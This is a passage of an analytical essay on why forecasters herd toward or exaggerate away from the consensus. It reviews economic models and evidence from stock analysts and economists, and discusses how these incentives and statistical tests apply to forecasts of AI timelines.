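When θ ≥ v, no equilibrium of this kind exists, and reports become vague again. When θ < v, forecasters keep shading their reports even after the audience understands that they do, unlike in the pure reputation model, because each step away from the honest forecast lowers their expected prize.

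She is honest at only one value of θ, where the two motives cancel. Marinovic and colleagues call this a knife-edge case. The value is θ = tv/(2(t + v)), so it depends on how well informed she is. It is 0.42v if her signal is five times as precise as the consensus and 0.08v if it is a fifth as precise. If every forecaster in a population has θ = v/4, the best-informed will exaggerate, the averagely informed will be honest, and the worst-informed can't credibly publish an exact date. People who face identical rewards may therefore distort their forecasts in opposite directions, so a researcher can't infer the distortion from a job title alone.

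### Newcomers and veterans

So far we have assumed that the forecaster doesn't know how good her own information is. If she does know, she has a new reason to exaggerate. Forecasters with better information end up further from the consensus, as the earlier example showed, so distance from the consensus looks like a sign of talent. A forecaster who wants to look talented will therefore move her forecast further from the consensus than her information justifies.

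Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model how this motive affects a manager who runs a project for years and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information, because a bold move suggests that he has learned something. Later he becomes too conservative and changes his investments too little when new information arrives, because a sharp change would suggest that what he learned before was wrong.

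For AI timelines, this would mean that a newcomer who believes 2033 publishes 2031. A veteran long associated with 2045 who now believes 2035 would publish 2041, underreacting in public but not in private.

Marinovic and colleagues describe an argument for the opposite pattern, in which young forecasters stay near the consensus because they have little idea of their own ability, while older ones are confident and exaggerate. The two arguments differ partly in what the audience sees. Prendergast and Stole's audience judges the manager from his decisions alone, without learning the truth. A forecast of AGI in 2050 resembles this case, because people will admire or mock it long before it resolves. A forecast of next year's benchmark scores is closer to the other case, where the audience learns the outcome. The same researcher could therefore be bold in one forecast and cautious in the other.

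### Ranges instead of single dates

Surveys such as LEAP often ask for percentiles, so a forecaster can distort the width of a range as well as its center. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (Jia, Keppo and Satopää, 2023) models experts who want their probability distributions to be accurate but also similar to those of other experts. In the model, these experts publish centers that are too close together and ranges that are too wide.

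Suppose a forecaster believes 2033, give or take four years, and expects everyone else to center on 2036. She can bring her distribution closer to theirs by moving it later and, less obviously, by widening it to cover more of their dates. A reader may then attribute all of the width to modesty, though some of it comes from conforming.

Jia and colleagues fitted their model to economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. On average, the experts put about 19% of their effort into making similar forecasts. The share rose from 1999 to 2007, dropped sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019.

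A simpler calculation shows roughly how large the shift is. Suppose the forecaster in the running example publishes a single date, and puts 81% of the weight on her squared error and 19% on her squared distance from the average published forecast. If every forecaster uses the same weights, she publishes about 2033.3, only four months later than the date she believes.

When herding is strong and forecasters publish single dates, new public information can make their forecasts less accurate. They give it too much weight, partly because they know the others will. Jia and colleagues found that this problem disappears when experts publish full distributions, which is a good reason to want percentiles when one prominent document, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, reaches every forecaster in the same week.

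### The rewards that AI forecasters face

None of these models is about AI timelines, so applying them means guessing how much each group of forecasters cares about its reputation, winning, and what the audience does next. Evidence from other kinds of forecasting supports some of those guesses.

#### Anonymous survey respondents

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answer privately, so a single answer can't affect their reputations, and they have no prize to win. Under the reputation and contest models, they therefore have no motive to distort their forecasts. But these models don't predict honest or careful answers either, since nobody rewards accuracy.

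Anonymous surveys call for caution because economic forecasters often send them the same figures they have already prepared for publication, according to industry experts whom Marinovic and colleagues cite. Changing the figure is a nuisance, and the survey's editor might notice the difference. A professor who has named a date in lectures will probably repeat it in a private survey.

Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters were more spread out than those in *Business Week*'s survey, which named its forecasters. They took this as a possible sign of more exaggeration under anonymity. The difference would fit equally well with herding among named forecasters but not anonymous ones. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found signs of strategic incentives in surveys of professional forecasters, who overreacted to their own information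 and underreacted to information that everyone had, as they would in a forecasting contest.

Professional economists sell forecasts and most machine-learning researchers don't, so the researchers probably forecast less strategically. This is an inference from their jobs, not a measurement.

#### Named academics

An academic who publishes a timeline under her own name mostly risks a reputation she earned for work other than forecasting. The reputation model predicts that she will shift her forecast toward what her colleagues expect.

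Seniority may strengthen the effect. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) model advisers who recommend either a safe or a risky course. Everyone sees whether the risky course worked, but the safe course reveals nothing and leaves the adviser's reputation unchanged. She recommends the risky course only if its chance of success exceeds L/(L + G), where L is the reputation she would lose if it failed and G is the reputation she would gain if it succeeded. If L equals G, the chance must exceed 50%, and if L is three times G, it must exceed 75%. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that L grows relative to G as her reputation grows, so the most respected advisers are the least willing to recommend the risky course.

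Forecasting AGI by 2028 seems riskier than forecasting it by 2050, because everyone will be able to check the earlier date within about two years, while a forecaster who says 2050 may have retired before anyone can check. By this logic, eminent academics would publish later dates than they believe. This reasoning would fail if their colleagues came to expect AGI by 2028, because the 2050 forecast could then also be checked in about two years. The prediction is conjecture for AI, and some studies of stock analysts suggest the opposite, with less experienced analysts herding more.

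#### Company leaders

The head of an AI company cares how people respond to a forecast. An early date may attract investors and recruits, but it may also alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious whether a leader would rather give an early date or a late one.

*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) reviews Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the standard model of advisers with something to gain. Suppose a leader knows when a milestone will arrive, the public thinks every date from 2027 to 2047 is equally likely, and the leader wants the public to believe a date two years earlier than the true one. If everyone knows this, exact dates aren't credible, because the public would add two years to whatever date the leader gave, and the leader would then give an even earlier one.

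Two broad statements can be credible. If the leader says "soon", meaning before 2041, the public expects 2034, the middle of that period. If the leader says "late", meaning after 2041, the public expects 2044. A leader who knows that the date is 2041 wants the public to believe 2039, which is five years from both 2034 and 2044, and so is indifferent between the two statements. The leader prefers to say "soon" if the date is earlier than 2041 and "late" if it is later. If the leader wanted the public to be wrong by five years or more, no statement would be credible.

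Marinovic and colleagues add a reward for optimism to their combined model, which shifts every forecast by the same number of years in the rewarded direction. Readers can subtract this shift if they know the size of the reward, but outsiders rarely know it.

Anthropic's forecast was far more exact than Crawford and Sobel's model would suggest. In March 2025 it told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, described Anthropic as the only AI company with an official timeline, as far as its author knew. It put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6% and predicted that everyone would see by mid-2027 that it had failed. Anthropic was less clear about the probability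 than the date, since some of its statements suggested more than 50% and others something closer to 25%.

This evidence doesn't establish the company's motive. The company could have been making a sales pitch, or it could have had better private information than outsiders, which would move even an honest forecast further from the consensus. Later events make the second explanation more plausible than it seemed at the time. The post extended METR's trend to predict time horizons of about three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and METR reported slightly more than that in May.

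One useful check is whether a leader gives the same date to investors, regulators and staff, who would react to it differently. Another is to compare forecasters who want opposite things. In a model Valsecchi describes, a decision-maker always gains from consulting two biased experts instead of one if their biases run in opposite directions.

#### Forum writers

People who write about timelines on blogs and forums compete for readers, which resembles the contest. They also want the respect of a small community that reads closely and remembers what they wrote, which resembles the reputation model. The combined model can produce either distortion, depending on which motive is stronger.

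Readers who choose between writers may create a different incentive. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, modeled a judge who must pick one of two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. The judge's own evidence lets her rule out claims that are far from the truth. If only one claim survives, she picks the speaker who made it. If both survive, her evidence can't distinguish them, and in the best equilibrium she favors the more extreme one.

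When the judge favors extreme claims, the expert stays honest, though the rule might seem to encourage both speakers to exaggerate. A quack would like to make moderate claims because they are the most likely to sound plausible, and the rule removes that advantage. If the judge tossed a coin instead, the temptation to match her expectations would return. The quack's claims also end up as varied as the expert's, so readers can't identify an ignorant forecaster by a preference for bold or cautious dates. The benchmark model assumes that the expert knows the answer, but in a more general version the better-informed speaker may be uncertain and still reports truthfully.

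The evidence about real forum writers concerns their sources more than their motives. Clarke, for example, suspected that many timelines came from about ten people. The Redwood Research post thanks Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, for comments or discussion. Such conversations can improve a forecast, but they also mean that two timelines share some of their reasoning before either is published.

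#### Users of scored platforms

Platforms that score every forecast come closest to rewarding honesty. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) uses data from a tournament in which experts gave probabilities for 166 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2013. The organizers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score, 0.21, by answering 70%. Answering 100% gives an expected score of 0.30.

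The organizers also displayed the best 20 scores on leaderboards to reward forecasters with status, which brought back some of the incentives of a contest. If everybody believes an event is 70% likely, a forecaster who answers 100% will beat all the others on that question seven times out of ten. But doing this over 166 reasonably independent questions would almost certainly ruin her score.

AI questions are less independent. A forecaster who bets boldly on fast progress will do well on most of them if progress is fast and badly on most of them if it is slow. Even a leaderboard of forty AI questions is therefore somewhat like a single-question contest, and it should tempt users who want a top place to exaggerate. Users who only want a good average have no such reason, and those with nothing to add to the community prediction can honestly copy it. We can only guess how many Metaculus users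 belong to each type until someone examines their individual histories.

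## Tests for herding and what they found among financial and economic forecasters

Incentives can pull forecasters toward the consensus or away from it, so only data can show which effect is stronger in a particular group. Researchers have mostly studied stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, and professional economists, who forecast inflation and growth. Both groups have made many thousands of forecasts that resolved within months, which provides data for the tests.

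### Why a narrow spread proves nothing

One test for herding compares how much forecasters disagree with how wrong they are. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, did this for about 2,800 companies in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan between 1987 and 2004. They divided the typical forecast error by the typical spread among analysts of the same company. The ratio was about 7 for EU companies, 10 for the large US companies in the S&P index, 20 for Britain and Japan, and 40 for all the US companies together. They argued that rational analysts would disagree by about as much as they erred, so only copying could explain such large ratios.

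But honest analysts can produce the same ratios. In the earlier model, where v is the precision of public information and t is the precision of private information, honest forecasts share the public errors, so

error / spread = √(1 + v/t)

When the private signal and the public expectation are equally precise, the ratio is 1.4. When the private signal is a ninth as precise, the ratio is 3.2. It reaches 10 only when public information is 99 times as precise as the private signal, which means analysts know hardly anything the public doesn't. That is believable for earnings, because Guedj and Bouchaud found that analysts' forecasts a year ahead were no more accurate than assuming earnings would stay the same as last year.

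A large ratio of error to spread doesn't rule out exaggeration. Suppose public information is 100 times as precise as each private signal, and every analyst gives her own signal twice the weight it deserves. The typical error will still be about five times the spread, so by Guedj and Bouchaud's reasoning these analysts would be herding. Unforeseeable events also raise the ratio. If a company's factory burns down, every analyst's error grows but the spread doesn't change.

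The spread of analysts' forecasts does give some indication of uncertainty. Among the S&P companies, the correlation between analysts' disagreement and the size of their error was 0.46, so they tended to be further off when they disagreed more. But on average they were wrong even when they agreed completely.

### The overshoot test

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test that doesn't depend on the spread of forecasts. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share, but an analyst who has weighed everything she knows settles on a middle estimate of $1.10, meaning she thinks the outcome is as likely to be above that figure as below it. If she honestly publishes her middle estimates for many companies, they should overshoot the outcome about half the time.

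If she herds and publishes $1.05, the outcome will exceed her forecast more than half the time, because she has lowered it from her own middle estimate. If she exaggerates and publishes $1.20, the outcome will fall below her forecast more than half the time. Both patterns reverse for forecasts below the consensus.

To run the test, a researcher finds the share of forecasts above the consensus that overshot the outcome and the share of forecasts below the consensus that undershot it, using the consensus at the time each forecast was made. The test statistic, S, is the average of the two shares. An S of one-half means no bias toward or away from the consensus, less than one-half means herding, and more than one-half means exaggeration.

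The invented results below show how this works for 200 forecasts, half above the consensus and half below. In the last three rows, a recession that nobody predicted makes earnings lower than expected.

| Forecasters | Above the consensus: overshot | Below the consensus: undershot | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary year | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Herding, ordinary year | 35 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.35 |
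| Exaggerating, ordinary year | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Honest, surprise recession | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Herding, surprise recession | 56 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 0.37 |
| Exaggerating, surprise recession | 82 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 0.63 |

Because earnings were low in the recession, 70% of the honest analysts' above-consensus forecasts overshot, 20 points more than would have without the recession. The share of their below-consensus forecasts that undershot fell by 20 points for the same reason. Averaging the two shares cancels the shock, whereas a researcher who looked only at the above-consensus forecasts would think the analysts had exaggerated. Averaging also cancels any optimism that all the analysts share, since forecasts that are all too high have the same effect as earnings that are all too low.

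When analysts herd or exaggerate, the effects of a shared shock on the two shares cancel only partly, and S moves toward one-half. If a disaster made every forecast too high, the shares would be 100% and 0%, and S would be one-half however the analysts had behaved. A shared shock that affects both sides equally can therefore hide herding but can't create the appearance of it.

Researchers should check that last condition. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts were above the consensus in a recession year and 20 of 100 were in an ordinary year. With the table's shares for honest forecasters, 66 of the 100 forecasts above the consensus across both years would overshoot, and 46 of the 100 below it would undershoot. S would be 0.56, which looks like mild exaggeration even though the forecasters are honest.

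The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of forecasts. If the forecasts are independent, the standard error of S for honest forecasters is a quarter of √(1/A + 1/B), where A and B are the numbers of forecasts above and below the consensus. With 100 on each side, it is about 0.035, so honest forecasters would be very unlikely to produce the herders' 0.35 in the table by chance. With 20 on each side, it is 0.079, and S must be below about 0.35 or above about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

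### What analysts do with earnings forecasts

Bernhardt and colleagues found that stock analysts, instead of herding, published earnings forecasts that were too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information.

The economist Eric Zitzewitz had already measured the size of the exaggeration as well as its direction. Researchers can't see an analyst's honest forecasts, but over many forecasts the outcomes should match them on average. If an analyst's forecasts are typically 10 cents from the consensus and the outcomes are typically 5 cents from it in the same direction, she has doubled the distance between her honest forecasts and the consensus, so her exaggeration factor is 2. Zitzewitz estimated an average factor of about 2.4 for analysts in I/B/E/S, a large database of earnings forecasts. At that average, an analyst who believed a company would earn 10 cents more than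 the consensus would publish a forecast 24 cents above it.

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found much less exaggeration in a different database, with 1.37 million forecasts by 5,306 analysts between 1985 and 2001. On average, a forecast one cent from the consensus overshot the outcome by 0.19 cents. The outcome was therefore 0.81 cents from the consensus, so the forecast exaggerated the difference by a factor of about 1.2.

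Their results also show why a researcher should average the two sides instead of pooling all the forecasts. Overall, 50.6% of forecasts overshot the outcome in the direction they differed from the consensus, which looks almost perfectly honest. But the share was 67.4% for forecasts above the consensus and only 41.2% for those below. These figures imply that about 36% of the forecasts were above the consensus, so the pooled figure gives more weight to those below. The plain average of the two shares is 54.3%, which suggests modest exaggeration.

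The gap between the two sides is bigger than the exaggeration. Chen and Jiang concluded that analysts give good news too much weight and bad news too little, although optimism shared by all analysts would also produce a gap like this. The imbalance was greater among analysts whose employers did investment banking for the company they covered and so had a reason to please its managers.

Analysts might exaggerate because they overestimate their own skill, or because they want to look skilled and generate trades for their employers. Chen and Jiang tried to distinguish these explanations. They measured skill by how often an analyst's forecast fell on the same side of the consensus as the actual result. Among analysts with similar track records, the less skilled exaggerated more. Analysts also exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, where a striking forecast can bring in more commissions.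 Both findings fit deliberate exaggeration better than overconfidence, though the first could also arise because less skilled analysts make noisier forecasts.

### Career evidence

If analysts exaggerate, they do so despite some evidence that bold forecasts can put their jobs at risk. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts that differed from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if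 they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer.

These findings fit the career-concerns theory, which holds that being wrong alone hurts a forecaster's reputation more than being wrong along with others. But Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* found that optimism was rewarded as well as accuracy. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to prestigious brokerages, and among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus had better career moves. Optimism counted for more, and accuracy for less, when analysts covered stocks that their own employers had underwritten (helped to sell to investors). This would give analysts who want better jobs good reason to exaggerate good news and tone down bad news, as Chen and Jiang found analysts do.

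The evidence on job losses shows that novices had a reason to herd, but their closeness to the consensus doesn't show that they did, since honest forecasters who know less also stay close to it. A herder can even end up further from the consensus than an exaggerator. Suppose the errors in the public expectation of a company's earnings have a standard deviation of six cents. One analyst's signals have errors of the same size, so they deserve a weight of one-half, but she herds and gives them 0.4. A second analyst's signals have errors with a standard deviation of 18 cents and deserve a weight of one-tenth, but he exaggerates and gives them 0.15. Her forecasts will typically be 3.4 cents from the consensus and his 2.8 cents, so a researcher who measured herding by distance from the consensus would wrongly conclude that he herds more than she does.

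Other evidence on experience is contradictory, which makes it hard to draw a general rule about age or seniority. When Zitzewitz allowed for differences in information, he found that less experienced analysts exaggerated more, as one would expect of newcomers who want to look talented. Chen and Jiang found that analysts weighted information more efficiently early in their careers.

Analysts influence one another's forecasts, but this influence need not be herding. In *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, Cohn and Juergens (2014) tried to separate it from the effect of news that reaches several analysts at once. They estimated that an analyst raises her forecast by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent by which another analyst's new forecast exceeds it. More reputable analysts had more influence, which is consistent with sensible deference. Cohn and Juergens found no support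 for career concerns as a cause of either herding or exaggeration.

### Why recommendations give a different answer

Analysts also recommend whether to buy or sell a stock, usually on a five-level scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". A recommendation has no single outcome to overshoot, so Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, looked at how share prices reacted instead. They reasoned that if analysts are reluctant to depart from the consensus, one who does must have strong evidence. Investors who understand this will react more to a recommendation that moves away from the consensus than to one that moves toward it.

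Jegadeesh and Kim studied 49,255 one-level changes in analysts' recommendations between 1993 and 2005. On the day of a change, the share price moved about 2.05% in the direction of the change if the new recommendation matched the consensus. It moved a further 0.75 percentage points for each level by which the new recommendation went past the consensus. An upgrade to one level above the consensus therefore raised the price by about 2.8%, and an upgrade to one level below raised it by about 1.3%. They concluded that analysts herd and that investors know it. The effect was stronger for downgrades than upgrades, and stronger for analysts at the largest brokerages. It was weaker when analysts already disagreed a lot, and experience made no difference.

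Jegadeesh and Kim's result was much the same when they dropped recommendation changes made close to an earnings announcement, and when they dropped those made within five days of a change by another analyst. But their method assumes that all analysts' private information is equally precise. If some analysts have better information than others, honest ones with strong evidence will move away from the consensus more often, and investors will react more strongly to those moves even if nobody herds. The result is therefore weaker evidence of herding than an overshoot share well below one-half would be.

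The same analysts may still exaggerate in earnings forecasts and herd in recommendations. An earnings forecast can differ from the consensus by a cent or two, and the company soon reports a figure that shows whether the forecast was right. A recommendation has only five levels, so an analyst who disagrees slightly must either match the consensus or depart from it conspicuously. No reported figure shows whether the recommendation was right, so clients may judge the analyst partly by what other analysts said.

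Bad news also seems to make analysts more cautious in both stock recommendations and earnings forecasts. Jegadeesh and Kim found more herding in downgrades, and Chen and Jiang found that analysts gave private information too little weight when it was less favorable than the consensus. Some earnings forecasts therefore show behavior that resembles herding, though the average result does not. A company's managers dislike gloomy forecasts as much as downgrades, so analysts have a reason to soften both.

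### How noise can look like herding

The tests so far assume that forecasters differ because they have different information. Clements pointed out that they may also differ because of noise, meaning anything that moves a forecast without making it more accurate. Noise can arise even if forecasters never look at each other's forecasts. For example, one economist might use a slightly worse statistical model, another might hold a fixed belief about long-run growth, and a third might dislike underestimating inflation more than overestimating it.

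A common test for herding checks whether forecasters above the consensus tend to revise downward, and those below it upward. Suppose the consensus for inflation is 2% and a forecaster publishes 2.6% because of a quirk in her method. Next quarter the quirk is gone, and she forecasts 2% for the same period. She would look like a herder on this test. But if inflation turns out to be 2%, her first forecast overshot in the direction of her disagreement with the consensus, so the overshoot test would count it as evidence of exaggeration.

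Clements calculated how large these effects would be in a simple model. Suppose half of any change in inflation carries over to the next quarter, forecasters have no private information, and the noise in their forecasts has half the standard deviation of the quarterly shocks to inflation. His formulas imply that a forecaster will lower her next forecast by 0.8 points on average for each point she was above the consensus, which looks like strong herding. A regression of forecast errors on distance from the consensus would suggest that the same forecasters overshoot by 0.5 points for each point of distance, which looks like strong exaggeration.

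Slow updating can also mislead researchers into seeing herding. Some forecasters might revise only occasionally, perhaps because gathering the latest data takes time. The consensus moves in the meantime as others respond to news. When the slow forecasters later respond to the same news, their forecasts move toward the consensus, so they appear to be following it.

Researchers can also find false herding if they compare a forecaster with a consensus she could not have seen, such as the average of everyone's current forecasts. This average is more accurate than any one forecast because individual mistakes cancel out. A forecaster who hasn't seen it will differ from it only because of her own mistakes. Those mistakes will tend to disappear from her next forecast, so she will seem to return to the consensus. In Clements's model, the revision test then shows the strongest possible herding, a full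 point of revision for each point of distance, even if there is no noise.

#### US economic forecasts

Clements applied the tests to forecasts of inflation and output growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters up to 2013. He ran them separately for each of about 150 forecasters who had made at least ten forecasts at a given horizon. The revision test indicated herding for about 60% of inflation forecasters. The share was lower for output growth and fell to about a third at the shortest horizon. The overshoot test indicated the opposite, with S above one-half for more than 80% of inflation forecasters and slightly fewer for output growth.

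This contradictory pattern is what one should expect if noise is the main reason that forecasters differ. Clements also used a third test, which checks whether the level of an earlier consensus helps predict how far a forecaster will be from the consensus next time. In his model, noise alone doesn't produce a false result on this test. The test indicated herding or exaggeration for relatively few forecasters, and he concluded that there was little evidence of either. It can still fail if forecasters never learn the true past values of what they are forecasting.

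The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement in earlier research. Clements listed 20 studies of economic and business forecasters. Six of the seven published by 2003 found herding. Of the thirteen published from 2009 on, nine found exaggeration, one found herding, and the others found both or neither. Forecasters seem unlikely to have changed so much in a few years. A more likely explanation is that many later researchers used the overshoot test, which Bernhardt and colleagues published in 2006.

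Clements's argument also weakens the evidence that stock analysts exaggerate, since noise would raise both S and Zitzewitz's factor. Noise can't easily explain why analysts exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, but it could account for some of the factor of 2.4. Noise makes an overshoot result below one-half less likely, so such a result would be stronger evidence of herding than a revision test could provide. The revision test has the opposite weakness, so it is more convincing when it points to exaggeration.

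#### Exchange-rate forecasts

*Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a recent European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, found the same contradictory pattern in currency forecasts. It used monthly forecasts for nine currencies against the US dollar over periods of up to 30 years, ending in 2024. For most of the currencies, about 40 to 50 forecasters took part at any time, most of them at investment banks.

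The revision test indicated herding for nearly nine in ten forecasters when they were assumed to know the current consensus. The share fell to 46% when the test used an older consensus, which forecasters were more likely to have seen. The overshoot test instead indicated exaggeration, with S above one-half for 77% of forecasters. Averaged across currencies and horizons, Clements's version of the overshoot test, which uses the size of each error as well as its direction, indicated exaggeration for about half of the forecasters, herding for less than 2%, and neither for the rest.

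Allayioti and Garratt attributed most of the differences among forecasters to noise and differing views. They also suggested that currency strategists have good reason to exaggerate, because a distinctive forecast that proves right attracts clients.

The forecasters' poor accuracy suggests that noise played a large part. For each of the nine currencies, more than 90% of the forecasters had larger errors than a forecast of no change in the exchange rate over the next one, three or six months. Most of them would have done better by ignoring whatever led them to predict a change, which fits Clements's definition of noise. Some may also have exaggerated on purpose, but the overshoot test can't show how many.

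## Testing AI forecasts for herding

Nobody appears to have published an overshoot test of AI forecasts. The test measures how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and forecasts below it turn out too low. It works well for stock analysts' forecasts because companies report earnings every few months. Most of the AI timelines that people argue about, such as a forecast of AGI in 2050, have no outcome to compare against yet, so the test can be used only for short-range questions such as next year's benchmark scores.

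The test also needs individual forecasters' answers, which are hard to share. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) used Metaculus data under terms that prevent redistribution, so anyone who wants to check the results must ask Metaculus for the data.

### How many forecasts the test needs

Suppose AI forecasters exaggerate enough to make the true value of S, the test statistic, 0.6 instead of the honest 0.5. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With n independent forecasts, half on each side of the consensus, S has a standard deviation of 0.50/√n if the forecasters are honest and 0.49/√n if they exaggerate this much. A significant result must be at least 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5. S will clear that bar 80% of the time if its true value is another 0.84 standard deviations further out. The gap of 0.1 must therefore equal

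(1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) / √n

which makes n about 194. Detecting herding of the same size, with S at 0.4, takes just as many forecasts. Smaller distortions take far more. The 54.3% that Chen and Jiang's figures imply for stock analysts would require about 1,060.

Those forecasts have to be independent, and forecasts from hundreds of people answering the same question are not. In the earlier model, when a forecaster's signal and the consensus are equally precise, an honest forecast counts as evidence of exaggeration exactly when the signal was further from the truth than the consensus was. Over many questions this happens half the time, but on a single question it depends on how accurate the consensus was. If the consensus was almost right, nearly everyone's signal was worse, so nearly every forecast counts as evidence of exaggeration. If the consensus was far off, hardly any do.

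The results of two honest people on the same question therefore have a correlation of one-third, and k people answering it are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)/3)

independent forecasts. That is 2.5 for ten people and never more than three for any number. The test then needs about 65 questions, however many people answer each one. If each signal is only a ninth as precise as the consensus, the correlation falls to about one-sixth, and about 32 questions are enough.

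The best available data come from the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part. Seven of the questions asked for a number and now have outcomes: five benchmark scores, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem. Between 317 and 380 people answered each question, for a total of 2,442 answers, more than twelve times the 194 that the test seems to need. But in the equal-precision case, these answers are equivalent to at most 21 independent forecasts. A test with 21 forecasts has an 80% chance of detecting exaggeration only if S is about 0.8.

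At seven questions a year, collecting 65 questions would take about nine years. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced another round of the survey, which will add outcomes once 2026 ends. Even 65 may be too few, because a year of fast progress tends to raise most AI benchmarks together.

#### Choosing the consensus

The test can't detect herding if the consensus is the survey's own median. If the outcome is above the median, every answer below the median is also below the outcome. The share of those answers that undershoot is therefore 100%, and S can't be less than 0.5 even if everyone herded.

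This problem is worse when the median forecast is accurate. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Nearly everyone above the median overshot and everyone below it undershot, so S would be close to 1. The researcher would report extreme exaggeration only because the median was accurate.

The AI Digest survey didn't show respondents a consensus forecast that a researcher could use to test for herding. The starting points it gave them were the latest benchmark scores and revenue, not other people's forecasts.

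Yes-or-no questions need a different test, because the outcome is always 0% or 100% and every forecast in between misses it. A researcher can collect cases in which someone said 70% when the consensus was 60%. If these events happen 70% of the time, the forecasters were honest. If they happen 80% of the time, the forecasters gave their own information too little weight, as herders do. If they happen 65% of the time, the forecasters gave it too much weight. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 150 independent questions.

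### Copying on Metaculus

The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns some kind of influence but doesn't show whether people published what they believed. Critics of Metaculus have argued that its points reward lazy users for staying near the existing median. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, written by the volunteer Charles Dillon for Rethink Priorities, looked for signs of this in 626 yes-or-no questions on all topics that resolved within a year.

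If newcomers mostly copied the median, the middle half of the answers should narrow as more people joined. Instead it stayed about as wide, averaging 22 percentage points with four forecasters and 21 with both eight and 32. The median also kept moving, by an average of 9.4 points as a question went from four forecasters to eight, and by 7.4 points as it went from 16 to 32. If the answers were independent draws and no news arrived, that movement should have roughly halved. Dillon also found that the direction of one move didn't predict the direction of the next.

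This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't rule out a steady rate of copying. If a quarter of forecasters copied the median at every stage, the middle half of forecasts would be about a third narrower than it would be without copying, and it would stay that way as more people joined. Quartiles are also a crude measure for small groups. With the usual calculation, the middle half of four answers from an unchanging bell curve is on average only about three-quarters as wide as that of 32 answers, so a width that stays flat as the group grows could hide some narrowing.

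Some forecasters seem to copy the median. Forecasters tend to favor multiples of five, but one reader of the analysis found that predictions bunched at the median even on questions where it wasn't a multiple of five. This bunching shows that people use the median, but not whether they defer to it or herd toward it.

### Whom AI forecasters follow

Clarke suspected that many timelines come from about ten people. To follow this up, Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, asked users of two forums where people discuss AI risk whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Each of those answers was at least twice as common as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

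The results partly support the original guess. A few names dominate, and Clarke grouped three of the five into one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions. But Clarke had expected less variety and fewer people relying on their own judgement. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names defer to the popular ones, in which case the survey understates how concentrated the sources are.

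The respondents chose to take part, and some may have preferred to say that they think for themselves. Others may have deferred without noticing. Emrik, a reader who replied to Clarke's first post, argued that someone who hears a date along with technical reasons may think they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. Clarke admitted to often doing something like this.

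The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes an account by Eli Lifland, a prominent forecaster, of how his median date for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He had forgotten the exact reason, but thought it was "at least in part" that he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. By contrast, in 2021 he had discounted the views of people in AI safety because the field attracts those who expect AI soon.

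Lifland's account shows deference, since he says his own view changed. Some of the change could also have come from shared evidence, if the people around him told him things he hadn't known. The account doesn't show herding, because nothing suggests he published a date he didn't believe. He wrote the account from memory about a year and a half later.

### When people misjudge the consensus

Forecasters can only herd toward what they think others believe, and they may be wrong about that. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked each expert to estimate the chance that such minds will exist by 2040, and then to guess the median answer of their own expert group. Accurate guesses could earn the experts more money.

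| Expert group | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy (18 people) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
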